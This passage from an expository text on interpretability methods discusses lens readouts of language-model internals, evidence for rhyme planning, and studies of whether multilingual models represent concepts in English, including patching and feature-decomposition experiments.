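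A late lookup counts as planning only if the model chooses the rhyme word before writing the words that lead up to it. If the model retrieves the "-ayed" sound and picks "laid" at the final position, it did not plan the word. The sound was available earlier, but it fits many words and did not help choose the ones in between. If the model looks up the sound three words before the end, chooses "night" and writes "in the" to lead up to it, it planned "night", though only a short distance ahead. Most of the evidence from open models fits one of these two cases better than a plan made before the line begins.

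### When "fight" in a readout counts as a plan

After the first line "The soldier marched into the night," a readout at the start of the second line contained "fight". The word is related to soldiers and rhymes with "night", so it could appear for either reason even if the model hadn't planned to write it. One check is to change the rhyme but keep the subject, for example with "The soldier marched into the rain,". If "fight" ranks just as high, it probably reflects the subject. Another check is to compare "fight" with "sight", "bright" and other rhymes that the model doesn't go on to write. If they rank as high as "fight", the readout may reflect only the sound.

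The next step is to weaken the model's representation of "fight", or swap it for that of another word, only early in the line. If this changes the last word and a change of the same size in a random direction does not, the early representation helps cause the ending. Intervening just before the last word would not show this, because it could directly raise the probability of any word.

That would establish forward planning. Backward planning also requires the words in between to change in a way that suits the new ending. Researchers could remove the first line and have the model complete both "Prepared to face the coming" and "Prepared to face the morning". If "light" is more likely after "morning", and the same holds across many couplets, the model is choosing earlier words to fit a later one.

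## English words in non-English tasks, and why the language of a readout can mislead

The couplets and most of the other prompts so far were in English, so a readout could show the same word the model later wrote. When a model writes in another language, the off-task tokens in its middle-layer readouts are often English words. Some researchers have concluded from this that language models think in English.

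### From "fleur" to "花"

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) traced such words through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. Llama-2's training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese, though that was still about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" ("flower") without a translation. The correct next token was "花".

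The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the readouts went through three phases:

| Layers | Most likely word | Entropy | Token energy |
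|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Neither | About 14 bits | About 20% |
| 41–70 | English ("flower") | 1–2 bits | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese ("花") | Low | Rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 15 bits, so the early readouts are close to random. Token energy measures how closely the state lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, compared with how closely those rows line up with one another. A low value means that much of the state has little direct effect on any token's score.

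English also came before Chinese in the two smaller models, and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a word, English still came first for German, French and Russian, but for Chinese the two languages rose together. Tokenization may explain the difference. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens for the words.

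They deliberately avoided the tuned lens, since it could skip ahead from "flower" to "花", as it did from "Mars" to "red".

### An English word or a nearby concept

The model may use English as a pivot language, translating "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". Wendler and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which the middle layers hold a language-independent concept that lies closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. The low token energy fits this account, because most of the state points in directions that matter little for choosing a token. But a state could also hold an English word along with much other information, so low token energy doesn't rule out a pivot.

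A toy example shows how a concept can look like an English word. Suppose the first entry of the state represents the concept of a flower and the second represents how strongly the context favors Chinese. The unembedding row for "flower" is (2, −1), and the row for "花" is (1, 2). A middle state of (3, 0) gives "flower" a score of 6 and "花" a score of 3. If these are the only two words in the vocabulary, "flower" gets 95 percent of the probability, although the state contains nothing about language. If a later layer adds (0, 3), the scores become 3 and 9, and the model outputs "花".

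Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred account. They prompted each of four open models to write 720 sentences, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens's readouts. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four.

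Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, articles, prepositions and conjunctions rarely did. If a model composed a whole English sentence and then translated it, we would expect those words to appear in English too. The pattern fits better with concepts shared across languages, since "lake" and "lac" have the same meaning, while the French "du" has no single-word English equivalent.

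Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards 72 topic words, using vectors derived from sentences in five languages. The English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another of the five languages. They argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the models used a universal representation.

However, vectors for the same topic also pointed in fairly similar directions whatever language they came from. The English vectors might be better estimates of a shared concept because the models were trained on far more English. The experiment is good evidence of an English bias, but it doesn't show that the models use English words as an intermediate step.

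### Moving the language and the concept separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model can represent a concept separately from its language. They ran Llama-2-7B on one prompt that asked it to translate a German word into Italian and another that asked it to translate a French word into Chinese. Suppose the German word means "book" and the French word means "lemon". They copied the state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

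| Patched layer | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| After 16 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied state changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The last position therefore seems to receive the output language before the concept. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on recalling facts found the opposite order.

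In a second experiment, the researchers took the states for one concept from prompts in several languages, averaged them and inserted the average at the word to be translated. This improved the translations, whereas the average should have been an unusable mixture if each language had its own version of the concept. The same approach worked in six other models, and the model could also write a definition from the average alone.

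This is strong evidence against a separate concept for each input language, but it doesn't rule out an English pivot. If the model had already converted both "livre" and "Buch" into "book", the two states would be similar, and averaging them would do no harm.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the last state of the successful run into the failing one, layer by layer. As a control with the wrong content, they also copied in states from successful translations of unrelated sentences.

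In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching in a state from either the matching sentence or an unrelated one switched the output to English at about layer 16. At layer 15, patching raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points with the matching sentence and 7.8 with an unrelated one. At layer 16, the gain was 28.5 points with either. The content of the state began to affect the answers at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy with the matching state rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, while accuracy with unrelated states stayed close to the 25 percent expected by chance. In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the language also switched before the content had an effect, though at different depths, and the change was more gradual in Llama.

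Qian and Scherrer call the earlier signal a default to English. But the copied states in this comparison came from prompts that had asked for English, so the switch doesn't show that a request for Chinese also goes through English. A better argument for a default is that when the successful prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch was less common and usually came at layers 22 to 24 instead. It happened in 44 percent of cases from Khmer to Chinese and only 12 percent from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish. Some of those failures may be due to the method, since a model can also store the choice of language at positions the researchers did not patch.

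### Models with less English in their training

If the English words come from English-heavy training, models trained on a smaller share of English should show fewer of them. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on 54 translation tasks covering 13 languages. Aya-23-8B was trained on a balanced mix of languages, Llama 3.1-8B was trained mostly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is a version of Llama-2 trained extensively on additional Chinese text. At each layer and for each language, the researchers added up the logit lens's probabilities for all the listed synonyms of the answer.

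In English-to-Chinese translation, Llama's readouts were mostly English until the last layers, while Chinese-LLaMA's were mostly Chinese throughout. Aya's readouts at layers 20 to 27 contained several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Across all 54 tasks, the strength of 8 of the 13 languages differed significantly between Aya and Llama.

English was still the strongest language in Aya's middle layers. In the English-to-Chinese task, this result is hard to interpret because the English word is in the prompt. The Japanese words are more informative, although Japanese and Chinese share many written characters. The researchers used a dataset designed to limit this overlap.

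Across the full set of tasks, the language of the answer also affected the readouts more than the language of the question. For 12 of the 13 languages, a language's strength in the readouts changed significantly when it was the target, compared with 7 when it was the source. Middle-layer readouts may therefore partly reflect preparation for the output, not just a fixed internal language.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found a similar effect of training when models translated between languages other than English. English alternatives were strong in Llama-2-7B, weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. Further training to follow instructions, which is often less multilingual, made little difference.

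*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compares English-dominated models with models given further training in a second language and models trained mostly on non-English text from the start. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) summarizes related work in which Japanese models alternated between English and Japanese, depending on the target language. English is evidently not the only language that can appear in the intermediate layers.

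### Latin letters without English words

Some readouts look English only because they use the Latin alphabet. Gurgurov and colleagues studied transliteration, which rewrites a word in another script without translating it. They gave Llama-2-13B the Malayalam word for "tiger", which sounds roughly like "kaduva", and asked for it in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In the upper half of the model's layers, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" before the model wrote the corresponding parts in Devanagari. These fragments spell the Malayalam word in Latin letters, whereas "tiger" would have suggested an English word or a concept.

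The researchers then transliterated about 130 Malayalam words into five scripts, including Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic. They counted how often a romanized fragment ranked first with a probability above 10 percent in the last ten layers. Such fragments appeared in all five scripts and in every model tested, and were more common than in earlier work on translation and word repetition.

A romanized fragment preserves information about sound or spelling that a translation would lose, so it may be a clue to a planned word form. But the fragments appeared while the model was already writing the word, and Gurgurov and colleagues treat them as evidence of what the lens can decode, not of what the model uses.

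They did find components that affect the choice of script. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompts in Devanagari and in romanized Hindi, then copied the outputs of five attention heads from the Devanagari runs into the romanized ones. When they did this at every step, the answer switched to Devanagari on all 70 prompts. Copying the outputs of five random heads never caused a switch. When they set the outputs of the ten most influential heads to zero, 20 percent of the answers to Devanagari prompts came out in Latin letters. Nothing comparable happened in the other direction.

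Latin script therefore seems to be a kind of default, at least in this model. But these heads control the final script, and changing them doesn't show that the model produces "kaduva" internally before converting it. To test that, researchers would have to alter the romanized fragment, for example by replacing "ka" with "ma", and see whether the Devanagari output changes to match.

### Changing "big" changes a Chinese answer

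*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an intervention of this kind on English words. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long").

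So the model was using something that lay along the directions for "big" and "bigger". The readout alone could not have shown this, since the same study found that "Spanish" can appear in the readout while a model continues a Spanish text without using that label. The output also stayed in Chinese after the swap, so the model evidently kept the choice of language separate from the content that the swap replaced, as in the patching experiments on Llama-2.

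The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readouts. The researchers conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and keeps track of the target language. But the swap would have worked just as well on a concept of bigness that belongs to no language. The J-lens labels a direction with the token that the direction promotes on average, so the label "big" could come from that averaging.

The direction for "long" might also overlap with the one for 长. To test this, the researchers could swap 大 for 长 directly and compare the depths at which the two swaps take effect, as they did for spiders and ants. Swapping "Chinese" for "French" could also show whether the model uses the language label. If it does, the answer should change to the French word for "big".

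### "London" and "伦敦" from the same state

The J-lens averages a state's effects over a collection of texts, so the language of those texts can influence which words the lens shows. Suppose a middle layer represents London with strength x, and another part of the model represents the language of the text. The later layers then add x to the score for "London" in English text and to the score for "伦敦", the Chinese name, in Chinese text.

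A small increase in x therefore raises only "London" in English text and only "伦敦" in Chinese text. A lens fitted on English decodes the state as "London", and one fitted on Chinese decodes it as "伦敦". If 90 percent of the fitting corpus is English, the average effect is 0.9 on "London" and 0.1 on "伦敦", so "London" still ranks first. The state is the same in every case and contains no information about language.

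He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found this effect in real models. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom and saved the state at layer 26. From that state, the J-lens fitted on English gave "London" and the one fitted on Chinese gave "伦敦".

They then compared lenses at four layers, usually fitting each lens on 100 texts. They used 90 prompts to compare English with German and 80 for the other comparisons. For Ministral-3-8B, they also fitted two lenses on different texts in the same language, to measure how much of the disagreement came from the choice of texts. The ranges below cover the four layers.

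| Model and fitting languages | Different top token | Same dominant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese | 64–100% | 44–78% |
| Ministral-3-8B, English twice | 1–8% | 96–99% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Chinese twice | 2–10% | 84–99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese | 51–80% | 26–75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German | 29–80% | 36–81% |

The disagreement between English and German shows that readouts can disagree without a difference in script. Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 barely changed the rates. Linear maps similar to the tuned lens also disagreed, with English and Chinese differing on up to 94 percent of prompts.

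Different top tokens can belong to the same language, so He and colleagues also checked the script. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the top tokens were mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. This happened less often with 300 texts, and never on control prompts where the expected token was the same in both languages, such as a digit.

### Splitting a word's score into shared features

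The last column of the table comes from Sparse Readout Prism, the method after which the paper is named. It doesn't change the lens. Instead, it breaks each token's row in the unembedding matrix into a combination of features that many tokens can share:

row for a token = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

Here μ is the average row, each d is the direction of a feature, each z is how strongly that feature figures in the row, and r is whatever the features leave out. A sparse autoencoder learns the features by reconstructing these rows. Its training also uses some of the model's final-layer states on English text, to keep the top token's score accurate, but the features don't depend on the texts used to fit the lens. If h is the state after the lens has transformed it, the token's score splits in the same way:

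score = h·μ + z₁(h·d₁) + z₂(h·d₂) + … + h·r

For example, suppose the first entry of each vector stands for London in any language, the second for English and the third for Chinese. We leave out μ and r. Let the row for "London" be (3, 1, 0) and the row for "伦敦" be (3, 0, 1). If the English lens turns the state into (2, 1, 0), "London" scores 7 and "伦敦" scores 6. If the Chinese lens turns it into (2, 0, 1), the scores are reversed. The top words differ, but in both cases the London entry contributes 6 of the winning word's 7 points.

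He and colleagues call the feature with the largest contribution the dominant one. For Qwen at layer 26, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token for 51 percent of all prompts but had the same dominant feature for 75 percent. Among prompts where the top tokens differed, the dominant feature was the same in 44 percent of cases for Qwen and 60 to 61 percent for Ministral.

The overlap went beyond a single feature. Across all prompts and layers, the English and Chinese lenses' full sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 in both models. The similarity was below 0.10 for different concepts within the same kind of task, so features common to every answer can't explain most of the overlap. But Ministral lenses fitted on the same language had a similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, which suggests that the fitting corpus changes more than the name of a concept.

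Agreement was lowest at layer 21 of Qwen, the earliest layer tested, where the English and Chinese lenses shared a dominant feature on only 26 percent of prompts. A word that looks like a translation of another lens's top word may therefore come from rather different features, particularly in earlier layers.

The method can also separate the meanings of a single word. "Bug" has one row in the unembedding matrix, whether it refers to an insect or a software fault. In Qwen3.5-2B, He and colleagues used eight features for each meaning to predict which one an ambiguous word had in a new sentence. The predictions were right 89.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.8 percent when the features were chosen using shuffled labels. So an English word in a readout can be too broad to identify what the model represents, in addition to being in the wrong language.

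An autoencoder's features describe the unembedding matrix, not the steps of the model's computation, and a new autoencoder may divide the same score differently. A shared dominant feature makes a shared concept more plausible, but testing whether the model uses that concept still requires an intervention.

### When the methods disagree

The fitting corpus can't explain the original result on Llama-2, because the logit lens doesn't have one. The logit lens does use the unembedding matrix, whose rows for English words may lie closer to a shared concept, as in the "flower" example. Those rows may also have larger norms, which would favor English words in any readout.

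Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with a second lens and a third method that doesn't produce words, applying them to the same kinds of states in up to 12 models and 27 languages. With each lens, they produced short continuations from the middle layers and used a separate program to identify the language of each one. The third method learns, at each layer, where states from texts in each language usually lie, then estimates which language's states a new state most resembles.

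On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave far more weight to English than the other two methods. The tuned lens and the third method both gave more weight to the task's language. The tuned lens may again have done so because it skips ahead to the output. The third method learns from texts whose language is known, so it may be detecting leftover features of the input, such as the script, instead of the language in which the model computes.

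The researchers had no independent way to determine which method was right. They also found that the logit lens and the third method often disagreed throughout the training of two models, OLMo-2 and Apertus. A claim that a model works in English needs to specify what counts as English. A state may lie close to states from English text, produce English words through a lens, or contain an English word that the model goes on to translate, and a model could have one of these properties without the others.

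### Looking for a planned word in translation

When a model writes in another language, a planned word could appear in a readout only as its English translation. Schut and colleagues found a possible case in Llama-3.1-70B. They gave the model the Dutch prompt "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), and it continued with a passage about fruit and vegetables. "Growing" appeared in the readouts several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", which also means "to grow". Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may plan words in English.

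But the prompt already contains "telen", another Dutch verb for growing things, so "growing" could reflect what the model had read rather than what it was going to write. A matched prompt without that verb, such as "Ze kopen hun eigen" ("They buy their own"), would help separate these explanations. If "growing" still appeared whenever the model went on to write "kweken", and rarely otherwise, a plan would be more likely.

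Searching only for "kweken" would have missed the English word. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) handles this problem by searching in both English and Chinese, because its J-lens readouts of Qwen3-8B contained words from both languages. The researchers listed 15 English and 35 Chinese words as signs that the model considered a statement false, then counted how many appeared in the top ten at each token and layer. A longer list also produces more accidental matches, so a study of planning should apply the same list to prompts where the model writes something else.

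A translated word in a readout can show that the model has settled on a meaning, but it often can't show that the model has settled on a particular word. Suppose the first line of a German couplet ends in "Nacht" ("night") and the model ends the second with "Macht" ("power"). A readout at the line break might show "power". An English speaker could dismiss "power" as noise because it doesn't rhyme with "night", but it might be a translation of the planned word.

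It might equally stand for "Kraft", which can also mean "power" but doesn't rhyme with "Nacht". A concept shared across languages has no sound, so it can't make the couplet rhyme by itself. The model would also have to hold the "-acht" sound, or look it up in the first line when it needs it. A model can also hold a rhyme sound without having chosen a word. In the couplet experiments on Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break could change the rhyme, but there was no evidence that the model had already chosen a particular word.

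Spelling and grammar raise the same problem. When a model must choose a word that begins with a certain letter, the English translation in the readout may begin with a different one. A model that is about to write "the moon" needs "der" in German and "la" in French, because "Mond" is masculine and "lune" is feminine. A reader can't tell from "moon" in the readout which article will follow, even if the model has already chosen the noun.

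Researchers could test whether a model plans the German word itself by comparing two kinds of swap early in the line. Swapping "Macht" for "Kraft" mostly changes the sound, while swapping it for "Pracht" ("splendour") changes the meaning but keeps the rhyme. The first swap should have little effect if the model had planned only the meaning, and the second should have little effect if it had planned only the sound. Many such words are split into several tokens, so the researchers may need directions for whole words.

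Before drawing conclusions about the language of such a plan, they should refit the lens on German text and read the same states again. A second German lens, fitted on different texts, would show how much the readouts vary with the choice of texts. He and colleagues fitted one J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts in about 11 hours on a single A40 GPU, so refitting is feasible for open models. If "power" becomes "Macht" after the refit, the English word came from the lens. If it remains "power", the model may still hold a concept that lies closer to English, so the word does not prove that the plan is in English.

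Interventions can also test whether a model uses the same directions in different output languages. Researchers could swap the directions for "big" and "long" while the model answers in Chinese, French and German. If the answer changes to the right word each time, the model uses content along those directions in all three languages. To distinguish a shared concept from an English word, they could choose an English word with two meanings that the other languages express with different words, such as "bug". If strengthening its direction in a text about insects also promotes the Chinese word for a software fault, the model may be using the English word itself. If it promotes only the Chinese word for an insect, the model is more likely using a concept.
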